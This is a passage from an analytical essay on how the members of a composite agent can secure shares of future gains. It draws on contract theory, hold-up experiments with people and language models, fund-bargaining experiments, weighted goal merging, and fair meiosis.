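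The method cannot recover a fact that no longer affects anyone's payoff. In another of their examples, a widget comes out blue if its maker worked hard and red if he shirked, but the buyer doesn't care about the colour. A contract that mentions colour in advance can reward hard work without exposing the maker to any risk. If nobody thought of colour beforehand, nobody's later choices will reveal it, and the maker's pay has to depend on the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck. Members of a composite agent could have this problem whenever the only evidence of a member's effort is something none of them cares about.

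The method also requires a lot of foresight from the members. The part of a person that wants to compose can perhaps estimate what an extra free month would be worth to it, but it may have no idea what a new kind of computing power would be worth. In that case, it has no payoffs to write into a contract.

### The disagreement about renegotiation

Maskin and Tirole's basic result requires the parties to carry out the contract even when both would prefer to change it. Without this assumption, the buyer in their simplest example could reject the right good, pay nothing, and then offer 6 units for it. The seller has no use for the good, so she would accept and get 6 units instead of the promised 12.

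The challenges can fail for the same reason. If the historian lost a challenge, she and the carpenter would rather share the 200 units than give them to an outsider. The carpenter could therefore choose the money to make a justified challenge fail, then claim half of the 200.

The two sides of the dispute disagree on this point. Ilya Segal's 1999 model of complex contracts and Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), a reply to Maskin and Tirole, both assume that the parties cannot stop themselves from renegotiating. Evans's *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (2005) summarises the result, which is that a contract may then achieve nothing if many different goods could turn out to be the right one. A contract that named one good out of a hundred would nearly always name a wrong one, and the parties would have to bargain over the right one anyway.

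Economists often justify the assumption by noting that a court acts only when someone sues, so nobody can stop two parties who both want to cancel their contract. Maskin and Tirole doubt this. They suggest that the parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause letting either collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Anyone who signed a second contract would then have a reason to report it. Oliver Hart pointed out to them that the parties might get around a ban on second contracts by trading through a middleman.

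Maskin and Tirole agree that renegotiation is common and important in practice. They object that economists have no theory of why fully rational parties would leave themselves open to it, and they hope a theory of limited rationality will provide an explanation. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) still disputes some of the theoretical foundations of this work, though he considers its insights valuable.

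Renegotiation is also less of a problem if the parties dislike risk. Maskin and Tirole would then replace the payment to an outsider with a gamble between the two parties. Suppose only the historian is risk-averse, and she and the carpenter must toss a coin for a very large sum after a failed challenge. The carpenter gains nothing from the toss on average, so she no longer profits by making a justified challenge fail. The historian wants to avoid the toss, so she doesn't challenge honest reports. She might try to insure herself against it, but Maskin and Tirole reply that the two could prevent this by keeping the details of the random device secret.

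Evans offers another solution, in which the parties remain free to renegotiate. Under his contract, the buyer might choose the good and its price once the need is clear, while the seller holds a non-expiring option to trade on those terms. The seller can also decline and bargain over a new contract. Because the old terms remain available, this bargaining can have more than one outcome, and the outcome can depend on what each side did earlier. For example, if the buyer names too low a price, the outcome can shift in the seller's favour.

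Evans shows that both parties can then have good reason to invest efficiently. But this is only one of several equilibria, so the parties must also expect each other to reward good conduct. He cites evidence that customers, employees and experimental subjects consider sunk costs when they bargain.

### Options and remedies for breach

Some contracts can protect a contribution even if the parties may renegotiate. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) shows that an option contract is enough in a standard hold-up model, as long as a court can tell whether the seller delivered. The seller chooses whether to deliver, and her payment depends on that choice.

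For example, suppose a good is worth 20 units to a buyer. Making it costs the seller 14 units, or 8 if she first spends 4 on better tools. Without a contract, they split the gain from trade evenly. She would get 3 units without the tools but only 2 with them, after paying for them, so she doesn't buy them.

If the seller instead has the option to deliver the good for 16 units, she earns 2 units without the tools and 4 with them, so she buys the tools. The buyer also gets 4 units, one more than before, and cannot bargain the price down because the seller can deliver at that price.

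The ordinary legal remedies for breach can have a similar effect. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, consider a contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price. Under one remedy, specific performance, a court orders the parties to do what they agreed. Suppose a seller can invest to lower her costs by 1 unit for every item she makes. The buyer will need either 50 or 150 items, with equal probability, so the investment will save 100 units on average. They sign a contract for 100 items and agree to split evenly any gain from changing the quantity.

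| Items needed | Costs actually saved | What the seller gains from investing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 150 | 150 | 125 |
| Average | 100 | 100 |

If the buyer needs only 50 items, the seller could still insist on making 100, so the investment improves her bargaining position by more than it saves. Edlin and Reichelstein call the extra 25 units a breach subsidy. If the buyer needs 150, the seller has to share the savings on the 50 items the contract doesn't cover and loses 25 units, which they call a holdup tax. The two cancel out on average, so she has the right incentive to invest.

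The other remedy, expectation damages, lets a party break the contract if it pays the other party what that party would have earned from performance. This can also give the right incentive when only one party invests, but Edlin and Reichelstein find that it generally fails when both do. Specific performance can work for both under further conditions. It also requires less of the court, which only has to observe delivery and payment, whereas damages require it to estimate the victim's costs or valuation.

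A composite agent could use similar terms when a member can prepare in ways that make the new resources more useful to itself. In the earlier example of a person who wants both to compose and to sail, a guaranteed number of weeks at sea each year could give the part that wants to sail a reason to learn navigation before the person has a boat.

### When the contribution benefits someone else

The seller's tools and cost savings benefit the seller herself. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments "selfish" and use "cooperative" for those that directly benefit the investor's partner. They find that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract for cooperative investments has no value, and the parties do just as well to sign nothing and bargain afterwards.

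Sellers faced this problem in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. A seller could pay 8 units to adapt a product, which raised its value to one buyer from 10 to 22. No court could check whether the seller had adapted it, and the product was worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer's option price was 15, but a price of 11 shows more clearly how both sides could gain. The table assumes that a buyer who is free to name a price offers 1 unit.

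| Terms | Does the seller adapt the product? | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 1 | 9 |
| Sale at 11 in any case | No | 11 | −1 |
| Buyer's option at 11, no other sale allowed | Yes | 3 | 11 |
| Buyer's option at 11, later offers allowed | No | 1 | 9 |

A guaranteed sale at 11 pays the seller whether or not she adapts the product, so she doesn't adapt it, and a buyer who foresees this won't sign. An option to buy at 11 works better if it is the buyer's only chance to buy. He will then buy the adapted product, which is worth 22, but not the unadapted one, which is worth 10, so the seller has to adapt it to make the sale.

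If he can make a later offer, he lets the option lapse and offers 1. This saves him 10 units whether or not the seller has adapted the product, so his choice no longer rewards her for doing it. (How people and language models behave under such options is a separate question.)

Many contributions to an expansion are probably cooperative. The would-be composer's years of writing jingles, for example, would mostly benefit the part of him that wants to sail.

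### Breach and renegotiation

A settlement can be undone by breach, when one party departs from its terms against another's will, or by renegotiation, when everyone agrees to change them. It needs a different kind of protection against each.

Once the members hold the new resources, one can get more only if another gets less. If A is due 9 of 20 units and B is due 11, any other division gives one of them less, and that member will refuse to change the terms. A therefore needs protection only against B breaking the agreement. If there are several kinds of resource, A and B may both want to swap some of them, but each can refuse and keep its agreed share.

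The same goes for John and David's pizza contract. Whoever gains from the random draw has no reason to release the other from it, so the contract only needs to be protected against breach.

An unverifiable contribution may need more than this. Once the seller has adapted the product and the buyer has let the option lapse, both would rather trade at 1 unit than not trade. Protecting the seller from breach doesn't prevent this sale, because she agrees to it. To give her a reason to adapt the product, the parties would have to rule out the sale and leave a product worth 22 units unused. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* cites Joel Watson's more general 2007 result that parties can achieve the widest range of outcomes when they can rule out renegotiation.

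This suggests that some composite agents cannot protect such contributions. The committee in *Why Subagents?* makes any change that benefits one member and harms none. If the buyer and the seller were its members, it would approve the late sale at 1 unit, and a seller who foresaw this would not adapt the product. Members that accept every unanimous improvement therefore cannot commit to forgoing a mutual gain, however well they are protected from breach. This is an inference from models of buyers and sellers, and nobody in this debate has proved it for composite agents.

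The contracts in *Why Not Subagents?* work by taking away a member's veto, so they do not obviously help here, where the composite agent would have to refuse a change that no member wants to veto.

The inference applies only to members that accept any improvement, as those of a simple veto committee do. A seller who turned down 1 unit because she expected the buyer to offer 11 later could still recover her costs, as in Evans's equilibrium.

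A third member might also make the commitment unnecessary. Suppose the buyer and the seller must each report whether the seller adapted the product. The sale price is 11 units if both say she did and 1 unit if both say she didn't. If their reports differ, each pays 20 units to the third member, who would veto any proposal to cancel the fines. The seller adapts the product if she expects both to report truthfully, and no gain is lost. But both could give the same false report without paying a fine, so the scheme works only if each expects the other to be honest.

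## What happens in experiments when division is settled early or left open?

In theory, when a seller adapts a product for one buyer, an option protects the seller only if the two can rule out renegotiating the price later. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants and found that an option encouraged sellers to invest even when the buyer could renegotiate it. When Yao and colleagues gave language models the same choices, this effect disappeared.

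### What people did

Hoppe and Schmitz used the game described earlier, in which a seller can pay €8 to raise a product's value to one buyer from €10 to €22. The contract price was €15. Each pair played once, and if either person refused to take part, both earned nothing.

Different pairs played under different terms: no contract, a fixed price, an option that was the buyer's only chance to buy, or a renegotiable option that also let him decline and then offer his own price.

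| Terms | Should the seller adapt, in theory? | Pairs in which she did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 22 of 53 | 41.5% |
| Fixed price | No | 15 of 64 | 23.4% |
| Option | Yes | 50 of 55 | 90.9% |
| Renegotiable option | No | 43 of 64 | 67.2% |

These figures, which Yao and colleagues take from Hoppe and Schmitz's manuscript, cover every pair, including those in which someone refused to take part. The option without renegotiation worked almost as well as theory predicts. Under the other three sets of terms, theory predicts no investment, but many sellers invested.

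The fixed-price contract, which left nothing open, produced the least investment, less even than having no contract. It prevents a grateful buyer from paying extra for an adapted product, and a buyer who doesn't trust the seller would refuse to sign. The 23.4 per cent figure doesn't separate refusals to sign from cases where the seller signed and then did nothing.

Other experiments have also found less hold-up than theory predicts. Yao and colleagues cite one in which promises and threats both reduced hold-up, and fairness made the promises more credible than the threats. Another experiment tested the role of outside options. In theory, the hold-up problem is solved if the party that doesn't invest has an alternative good enough to set the price, because the investor only has to match that alternative and can keep whatever the investment adds. In the laboratory, investment was still too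 low in this case, and hold-up was milder than predicted when the alternative wasn't good enough to set the price.

### Contracts as reference points

The renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5 to 67.2 per cent, which is puzzling because the buyer could ignore it. A general concern for the other person's earnings doesn't easily explain the increase. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that standard models of such concern predict the same investment with the renegotiable option as without a contract, because in both cases the buyer can set the price once the seller has invested.

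Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that Hart and Moore's 2008 theory of contracts as reference points might instead explain the result. In this theory, people judge what they later receive by the contract they signed. Someone who gets less than the contract led her to expect feels cheated and may retaliate by what Hart and Moore call shading, such as doing worse work in ways no court can check.

A reference point could protect the seller. Suppose that without a contract she would accept 1 euro for an adapted product, but after signing an option at 15 euros she feels entitled to something near that price and would reject anything below 12. A buyer who understands this offers 12 and earns 10 euros. He would earn 7 by using the option and nothing by offering 1. The seller has 4 euros left after her costs. If she expected only 1 euro for an unadapted product, she would now have good reason to adapt it.

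In this example, the seller's anger is useful because the buyer anticipates it. A seller who would calmly accept 1 euro rather than nothing lacks this protection. Both parties must also recognise the same reference point. If the buyer thinks he is entitled to a bargain whenever he lets the option lapse, he may offer too little and lose the deal.

Reference points make it harder to decide how much a contract should leave open. A fixed price gives the parties little to feel cheated about, but it may prevent a sale if costs rise. A range of prices keeps the sale possible, but the seller may feel entitled to the top of the range while the buyer picks the bottom. In earlier experiments that tested this, buyers chose a price from the range, and sellers then chose the quality of the product.

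Those experiments supported the theory but left out informal agreements and renegotiation. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, added both and found that contracts still shaped what people felt entitled to. Informal agreements made the trade-off between rigid and flexible terms less severe, though people's expectations still clashed. They also found that parties sometimes do better by signing a simple, rigid contract and revising it if necessary than by trying to cover every contingency at the start.

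This would be useful for a composite agent that cannot foresee what an expansion will bring. Its members could agree on a simple division and change it later, and the original terms would still limit how much any member could demand. But this works only if the members care about the original terms once they are no longer binding.

### What language models did

Yao and colleagues tested whether two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, take them into account. One agent sold a product for its firm and the other bought for a customer, and each was instructed to maximise its own side's profit. The amounts were the human experiment's numbers in thousands of dollars, or three times that. The 96 scenarios included adapting a water treatment unit to an aquarium's tanks.

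The sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the non-renegotiable option and in none of the other 1,152. In 288 of those 1,152 games, there was no contract, but the prompt mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price. This mention had no effect on investment.

Since no seller adapted a product without firm protection, Yao and colleagues tested separately how buyers would respond if one did. They told buyers that the seller had already adapted the product, then let the buyers name a price. No buyer offered more than 1, even though the product was worth 22, or 66 when the amounts were tripled. The sellers had therefore been right to expect almost nothing for their investment.

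The agents' decisions about whether to take part are closer to a vote on expansion. Without a contract, every seller took part despite expecting to earn almost nothing. Taking part was free and did not commit the seller to invest, so a poor share was no reason to refuse. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign because it expected to pay 15 for an unadapted product worth 10. In later games with different numbers, every buyer signed when the fixed price was below the value of the unadapted product. So settling the terms early did not secure the buyers' consent when those terms would leave them worse off.

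Yao and colleagues tested whether the instruction to maximise profit explained these results by running 1,152 further games, half of them without it. Investment still occurred in every game with the non-renegotiable option and in none with the renegotiable option or without a contract. The only notable change was that GPT-6.1 Sol declined to take part as a seller in 6 of 96 games without a contract. But the prompts still described each agent as acting for a buyer or seller, and one of the two wordings still described the payoffs as profit, so it is hard to say how the models would behave with broader aims.

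Alternatively, the models may have just been repeating what textbooks say, that options encourage investment. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in 32 scenarios so that the usual answer was sometimes wrong. In one, the option price was 10 and the unadapted product was already worth 14. The buyer would use the option anyway, so the seller could only lose by paying to adapt the product. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind paid to adapt it.

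In other games, adapting the product would secure the sale but cost more than the option price (in one example, 30 for a price of 21). Again no seller adapted the product, but this is weaker evidence because only nine games reached that decision. Most of the others ended because one side declined a contract from which it expected to gain nothing.

In a separate test, the models played a buyer who made an investment, and then either the buyer or an automated seller named the price. In all 768 decisions, both models invested the most profitable amount when they set the price and nothing when the seller set it. Two smaller models nearly always invested nothing when the seller set the price. But when they set it themselves, they gave up much of their profit, and one did so mostly by offering far more than the lowest price the seller would have accepted. Members of a composite agent might likewise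 differ in how well they use a strong bargaining position.

The study is a preprint, and its main results come from two models playing one-shot games with few possible moves. Every game between two agents included GPT-6.1 Sol, so Claude Opus 5.5 never played against itself. Repeated dealings or a concern for reputation might make a renegotiable contract work again. The results still show that the contract's effect on people depended on something these models lacked or did not act on. Yao and colleagues mention a similar difference in an earlier experiment on employment contracts, where language models chose enforceable incentives and people often chose bonuses that relied on trust.

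### Dividing a fund before or after people contribute

A composite agent may have many members contributing to a common stock. *Baron and Ferejohn Bargaining over an Endogenous Fund* (Baranski, 2022) describes an experiment in which each member of a five-person group started with 50 tokens and could put any number of them into a fund. The experimenter doubled the fund, and the group then bargained over how to divide it. Everyone proposed a division, and a random draw selected one proposal for a vote. It passed if at least three of the five voted for it. Otherwise the group tried again. Participants played ten times, in a new group each time.

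Standard theory predicts that nobody will contribute. It assumes that proposers ignore who contributed what. The proposer then keeps three-fifths of the fund and gives one-fifth to each of two others, whose votes are enough to pass the proposal. Before the proposer is known, each member expects a fifth of the fund on average. A contributed token adds 2 tokens to the fund, so the contributor expects to get back only 0.4.

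In another version of the experiment, the groups agreed on percentage shares before anyone contributed. In theory, this should work slightly better. A member recovers the token it contributes only if its share of the fund is at least half. The proposer can therefore take a large share, which gives it a reason to contribute, and offer two others just enough to win their votes.

| Member | Share of the fund | Tokens contributed | Tokens at the end |
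|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 80% | 50 | 80 |
| Each of the two supporters | 10% | 0 | 60 |
| Each of the other two | 0% | 0 | 50 |

The supporters accept because they could also expect 60 tokens on average if they rejected the proposal and tried again. The group ends up with 300 tokens, compared with 250 if nobody contributed and 500 if everyone contributed everything.

The experiment produced the opposite result. Groups that bargained after contributing achieved almost the whole possible gain, while those that bargained first achieved almost none. The late bargainers gave larger shares to people who had put more in, although the theory had assumed they would ignore contributions. Nobody voted for a division that would have given them less than they had contributed.

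Producing the fund together also made people share it more widely. The table compares these groups with groups that divided a sum they had not produced.

| | Fund the members produced | Fund they were given |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | 26% | 40% |
| Divisions among three members | 30% | 80% |
| Divisions among all five | 56% | 10% |

Late division was still risky for contributors. The share of divisions that included only three members rose from 22 per cent in the first five games to 37 per cent in the last five, as some participants copied the less inclusive divisions they had seen.

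Settling shares in advance does not necessarily discourage contributions. The early agreements fixed each member's percentage regardless of how much that member later contributed. At most two of five people can have half the fund each, so at least three will always lose by contributing. Under an equal division, everyone gets 20 per cent and nobody has a reason to contribute. A binding agreement to divide the fund in proportion to contributions would return 2 tokens for each token a member put in, so everyone would have reason to contribute everything. But the group would have to be able to observe and verify the contributions.

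In a further version, groups decided how to divide half the fund before contributing and the other half afterwards, and they did about as badly as groups that settled everything first. If the first half were split equally and the second strictly by contributions, each contributed token would return 1.2 tokens, so a small departure from strict proportion in the second half would make contributing unprofitable.

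Theory can also explain the success of late division without assuming that anyone cares about fairness. If members expect later proposals to depend on what happened before, almost any division can be an equilibrium, including one in proportion to contributions. An equal division can be an equilibrium too, so a group needs a shared expectation that contributors will get more. People appear to have this expectation already when they join.

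### Why contributions have to be visible

In Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis's *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (2025), dividing the fund late helped only when members could see who had contributed. Groups of five started with 60 tokens each, and the fund was ten times the smallest contribution. One member could therefore leave everyone with an empty fund by contributing nothing, much as a single veto can stop an expansion.

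In the comparison groups, everyone knew from the start that they would split the fund equally. If all five contributed everything, each would end up with 120 tokens, and nobody could gain by contributing less. But if four members contributed 60 tokens and the fifth contributed none, the four would lose everything. Equal shares therefore gave each member a reason to contribute only if they trusted all the others to do the same.

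Contributions in these groups fell towards zero over ten games and averaged about 16 tokens. When members bargained afterwards and could see one another's contributions, the average was 38. Adding 150 tokens to the fund regardless of what members contributed raised the average to 41, but the increase from 38 was not statistically significant. When members bargained afterwards without seeing the contributions, they contributed no more than the comparison groups.

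The next table shows how much more a member received, on average, for each extra token it contributed. It also shows efficiency, the group's total as a percentage of the most it could have earned, leaving out the 150 extra tokens.

| How the group divided the fund | Received per extra token | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, as known in advance | 0.4 | 43% |
| By later bargaining, contributions visible | 1.8 | 60% |
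| The same, with 150 extra tokens | 1.9 | 65% |
| By later bargaining, contributions hidden | 0.6 | 48% |

A group in which nobody contributed would have had an efficiency of 50 per cent. Two kinds of group therefore did worse than if they had contributed nothing, because contributions above the smallest one were wasted. Even the groups that bargained with contributions visible achieved only part of the possible gain.

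People who had contributed at least as much as their group's median member rewarded contributions most. In the groups without the extra tokens, they offered others about 1.8 tokens more for each additional token contributed, while lower contributors offered about 1.3. The lower contributors also tried to keep more for themselves. High contributors made three-quarters of the proposals that passed, partly because people were more willing to vote for a high contributor's proposal even when the shares were the same.

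Baranski and colleagues let participants endorse one another as proposers, which could give members who had contributed more the chance to divide the fund. This worked in some sessions and backfired in others, depending on whether participants endorsed high contributors. A fixed rule that gave higher contributors a better chance of proposing raised contributions above the level in groups where everyone had an equal chance.

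The participants did not foresee how later bargaining would reward them. In the first game, contributions were about the same in all groups, and they diverged only as people learned what happened afterwards. The result is less useful for predicting a vote on a large expansion, which may happen only once, because a member that has never seen the others reward a contribution has little reason to expect it.

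### Pairs that turned down a profitable venture

The experiments so far measure how much people contribute. *Equity and Efficiency in the Organization of Firms*, by Hossain, Lyons and Siow (2018), comes closest to a unanimous decision to expand. Each participant had a job at a known wage and could leave it to start a business with a partner, with one making chairs and the other tables. The two had two and a half minutes to discuss the venture in a free-form chat. The business went ahead only if both agreed to start it and agreed on how to divide the profit. Otherwise each earned the wage.

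The division was settled before the venture and was binding. Both participants knew the profit and both wages. The 124 participants turned down more than a quarter of the ventures that earned more than their combined wages, though in theory they should have accepted all of them.

Partners were more likely to fail to agree when an equal split would have left one of them earning less than his wage. For example, suppose a venture would earn 420 and the partners would otherwise earn wages of 225 and 135. Together they would gain 60, but an equal split would give each 210, so the better-paid partner would lose 15. If he got 255 and his partner got 165, each would gain 30. This division makes their gains equal but not their earnings, and the partners may disagree about which should be equal.

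Hossain and colleagues express this in a simple model. Player 1 receives x₁ and player 2 receives x₂, while their wages are w₁ and w₂. A player who thinks equal earnings are fair has the utility

uᵢ = xᵢ − α|x₁ − x₂|

and one who thinks equal gains are fair has the utility

uᵢ = xᵢ − α|(x₁ − w₁) − (x₂ − w₂)|

where α measures how much the player dislikes unfairness. In their example, α is 0.75, the better-paid player wants equal gains and the other wants equal earnings. The better-paid player then needs at least 243 to prefer the venture to his wage. The other player will let him have at most 240, because a more unequal division would bother her more than returning to her old job. No division satisfies both, so they forgo a gain of 60.

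If the wages were 190 and 170, their total would be the same, but an equal split would give both players more than their wages. The better-paid player would need only 208 and the other would let him have up to 226, so they could easily agree. A difference in present holdings can therefore prevent an expansion even if the total gain is the same and the division is binding.

The experimenters' description of the venture also affected how often pairs chose efficiently. Some sessions described the two people as partners sharing revenue. Others described one as the owner, who paid the other a salary, although the possible earnings were identical. Inefficient choices, nearly all of which were profitable ventures that the pair declined, fell from 34.4 per cent under the first description to 22 per cent under the second. The owners did not earn more than their employees, so the drop was probably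 not due to one side gaining power. Participants who called themselves partners mentioned equal profits more often in the chats, and those conversations were less likely to end in a venture.

The concern for equality that stopped some worthwhile ventures also led some people called "partners" to accept a loss. When an equal split would leave one person worse off, about 15 per cent of the partnerships that formed still chose it, compared with less than 1 per cent of the businesses with an owner and an employee.

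Other explanations account for less of the failure. Most participants had identified the most profitable way to produce before the chat began, and few pairs ran out of time. However, larger gains made agreement more likely, and the stakes were small, with average earnings of about $25 for the whole session. People might be more willing to accept an unequal division if refusing it cost them a lot of money.

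### What carries over to the members of one agent

The experiments with language models suggest that members who cared only about their own goals might accept an expansion that required no sacrifice from them, even if they expected a poor share, but might contribute nothing that others could later exploit. The experiments with people are harder to apply, because participants brought ideas of fairness that a member of a composite agent may not have. A drive for food, for example, may be unaffected by whether another drive has earned its share.

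Majority rule also helped encourage contributions in both of Baranski's experiments. Suppose four members each put 50 tokens into the doubled fund and the fifth puts in none. The four can vote to share the 400 tokens among themselves, so each gets 100. If the division required unanimous consent, the fifth could block it. If no one received a share without an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution would give each member 80 tokens. The fifth would end up with 130 tokens, including the 50 it kept, and the four contributors with only 80 each. Each contributed token would again return only 0.4 tokens to its contributor, so everyone would have a reason to hold back.

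Members under the unanimity rule could still reward contributors if they all expected a division that did so and would refuse any other. They could do this without feeling that the division was fair, but they would have to see who had contributed and agree on what each contribution was worth. This may be hard in a mind where one member gives up time, another gives up influence and a third only consents.

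A concern for fairness might also be a disadvantage for a composite agent whose members start with unequal holdings. If two members had the wages in Hossain and colleagues' example and no concern for fairness, both would gain from any binding division that gave the better-paid one between 225 and 285. They might haggle over the 60 units, but neither would have a reason to reject a gain because it was smaller than the other's.

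## What must an agent contain for its members' commitments to bind?

The settlement that gives A 9 of 20 units works only if A can rely on B to honor its promise once B is strong enough to keep 16. Members of one agent usually can't sue each other over such a promise, as two firms could, so whatever makes B hand over the units has to be inside the agent.

A person can sometimes rely on an outside enforcer. The would-be composer could pay a quarter of his wages into a trust that releases money only for months spent writing music, and a court would hold the trustee to the terms. But the trust wouldn't protect his attention, and no court would help if sailing took up all his free evenings.

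### What it takes to pay A

To give A its share, the agent must still be able to tell which of its parts is A. It needs a record of the terms that lasts at least until the resources arrive. If A is owed 45 per cent rather than a fixed number of units, the agent also needs an accurate count of its resources, since B could report 14 units instead of 20 and hand over 6.3 instead of 9. The agent also needs a mechanism to stop B from keeping A's share, and B must not be able to remove or take over that mechanism, even after the expansion has made B stronger. All of this must survive if the agent later rewrites parts of itself.

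Identifying A may be difficult. In Lee and colleagues' model of members as probability distributions, any composite can result from many different sets of members. For example, a composite that gives three outcomes equal probability might combine, with equal weights, one member that considers the first outcome four times as likely as each of the others and one that considers it a quarter as likely. A pair that disagreed in the same way about the second outcome would produce the same composite. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't reveal whose claims it should honour, so the agent needs a separate record of its members.

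The record must also cover members that divide. If every member has a right to 5 units, a member that splits in two could claim 10. Lee and colleagues' model avoids this, because replacing a member with several parts changes nothing if the parts together amount to the old member and share its old weight. A settlement could likewise have the parts share a single claim. But Lee and colleagues also prove that a member can gain from joining a composite while one of its own parts loses. B might therefore vote for an expansion that part of B would have vetoed, and whether that veto counts depends on whether the record lists that part as a member.

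### Merging the members' goals

The members could avoid the enforcement problem by merging their goals into one. The agent would then maximise a weighted sum of their satisfaction, and no separate member would remain to break the terms. But fixing the weights does not guarantee each member a fixed share of the future gains.

Suppose an agent has two members, A and B, whose satisfaction is the square root of the units each receives, and it gives both equal weight. If A gets a units and B gets b, the agent maximises √a + √b, so with 10 units each member gets 5. Suppose an expansion then brings the stock to 20 units and triples the satisfaction B gets from a given number of units. The agent now maximises √a + 3√b. An extra unit adds the same satisfaction whether it goes to A or B when B has nine times as many units as A, so A gets 2 and B gets 18. A has 3 fewer units than before the expansion,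 even though nobody has changed the weights or broken a promise.

The table compares this rule with two others.

| Rule | A and B before the expansion | A and B after it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum, equal weights | 5 and 5 | 2 and 18 |
| The same, with a floor of 5 units each | 5 and 5 | 5 and 15 |
| Largest product | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |

The product rule maximises √a × 3√b. Like the Nash bargaining solution, it ignores the scale of each member's satisfaction, so the factor of 3 makes no difference. The result is the same as keeping the weighted sum and tripling A's weight. But the product rule doesn't always protect everyone. When the shared server gained processing power, the archivist lost one of its four tasks under this rule.

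Like the two users of the shared server, members might still choose the fixed weights if they didn't know whom the expansion would favour. If the expansion is equally likely to triple A's satisfaction or B's, each member's expected satisfaction is about 7.1 under the fixed weights and 6.3 under the product rule. But one of them will end up with 2 units and will try to undo the merger if that is possible, so the merger has to be irreversible.

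Fixed weights work less well when the members disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure they will show it as green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can do as well for both.

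He shows that an efficient machine must instead multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. The weights stay fixed only if the parties share the same beliefs, as in an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that adjusts its weights this way and studied it in a simple environment.

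This is a risky way to protect a share of an expansion. After three observations like the one in the cake example, all in Alice's favour, her weight would be 729 times Bob's. A member could lose nearly all its influence because it was wrong about matters unrelated to the new resources. It would have agreed to the rule because it expected its own predictions to come true, and would regret it later.

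Critch also points out that efficiency alone isn't enough for a bargain. A machine that served only one party would be efficient, and some efficient machines leave a party with less than its fallback. The parties may also exaggerate their fallbacks or misreport their beliefs to get a better deal. Lee and colleagues construct groups for which every choice of weights in a merger leaves at least one member worse off than it was alone. Like their other results, this one applies to expansion only by analogy.

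### Separate holdings with floors

A and B could instead keep separate accounts, each with a guaranteed minimum. A can check a floor of 9 units more easily than a promise of 45 per cent, because it only has to count its own units. B then gains nothing by hiding the size of the whole stock.

A fixed floor also becomes less of a burden on the stronger member as the stock grows. If later expansions brought the stock to 2,000 units, a floor of 9 units would take less than half of one per cent of it, while a claim to 45 per cent would take 900 units from B. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo observes that he can usually fulfil the wishes of his past selves with little sacrifice, because he is now smarter and has more resources. His point applies best to claims of a fixed size. But a fixed floor gives A no share in later growth.

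Someone still has to keep B out of A's account. The simplest protection is to hold A's units in a form that B can't use. The would-be composer could spend part of his first year's wages on composition lessons, and the part of him that wants to sail couldn't use the skill. A piano would offer less protection, since he could sell it to pay for a boat. Holding units this way protects only what A can use in that form, and it requires choosing the form before anyone knows what A will need.

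Otherwise the accounts need a guard. Suppose a third member, C, can block any payment out of A's account. If B broke the settlement, it would gain 5 units and A would lose 5, so B can offer C almost as much to allow the payment as A can offer C to block it. C is a more reliable guard if it has its own account and expects B to try to take from that one next. Even then, C must be strong enough to block B after the expansion, so the members need to compare C's strength with B's future power rather than its current power.

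Accounts also require clear boundaries between what each member controls. Ngo suggests drawing such boundaries to stop a coalition from becoming dysfunctional as more subagents weigh in on each decision. He also considers reorganising the subagents from time to time, but notes that they would struggle to trust a reorganisation imposed from the top. A would have good reason for distrust if B redrew the boundaries.

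### Fair lotteries

Members can also align their interests by leaving the division to chance. The loser of a single coin toss may reject the result, but a lottery found in biology works better.

When a sexually reproducing organism makes eggs or sperm, a type of cell division called meiosis halves the number of chromosomes. If meiosis is fair, each gene has a 50 per cent chance of getting into any particular egg or sperm cell. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, compares this to the philosophers' device of choosing social rules without knowing which member of society one will be. Fair meiosis aligns the interests of all the genes in an organism because, as long as the odds stay fixed, every gene does better when the organism has more offspring. A gene present in one copy reaches 5 offspring on average if the organism has 10, and 6 if it has 12.

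This is close to unanimous support for expansion, and it depends on two features that a single coin toss lacks: each egg or sperm cell gets a new draw, and the draws come after the genes have contributed to the organism. The would-be composer could imitate this by tossing a coin each free morning to decide between music and sailing. Over 400 mornings, each part would very probably get between 180 and 220. A part that lost one toss would give up only a morning, so it would have little reason to overturn the result.

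The lottery that decides which genes are inherited still needs enforcement, because some genes bias it in their own favour. Certain genes kill the sperm or other sex cells that do not inherit them, and *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* reports that an organism with a single copy of such a gene can pass it to up to 100 per cent of its offspring. Suppressors of these genes often evolve in response.

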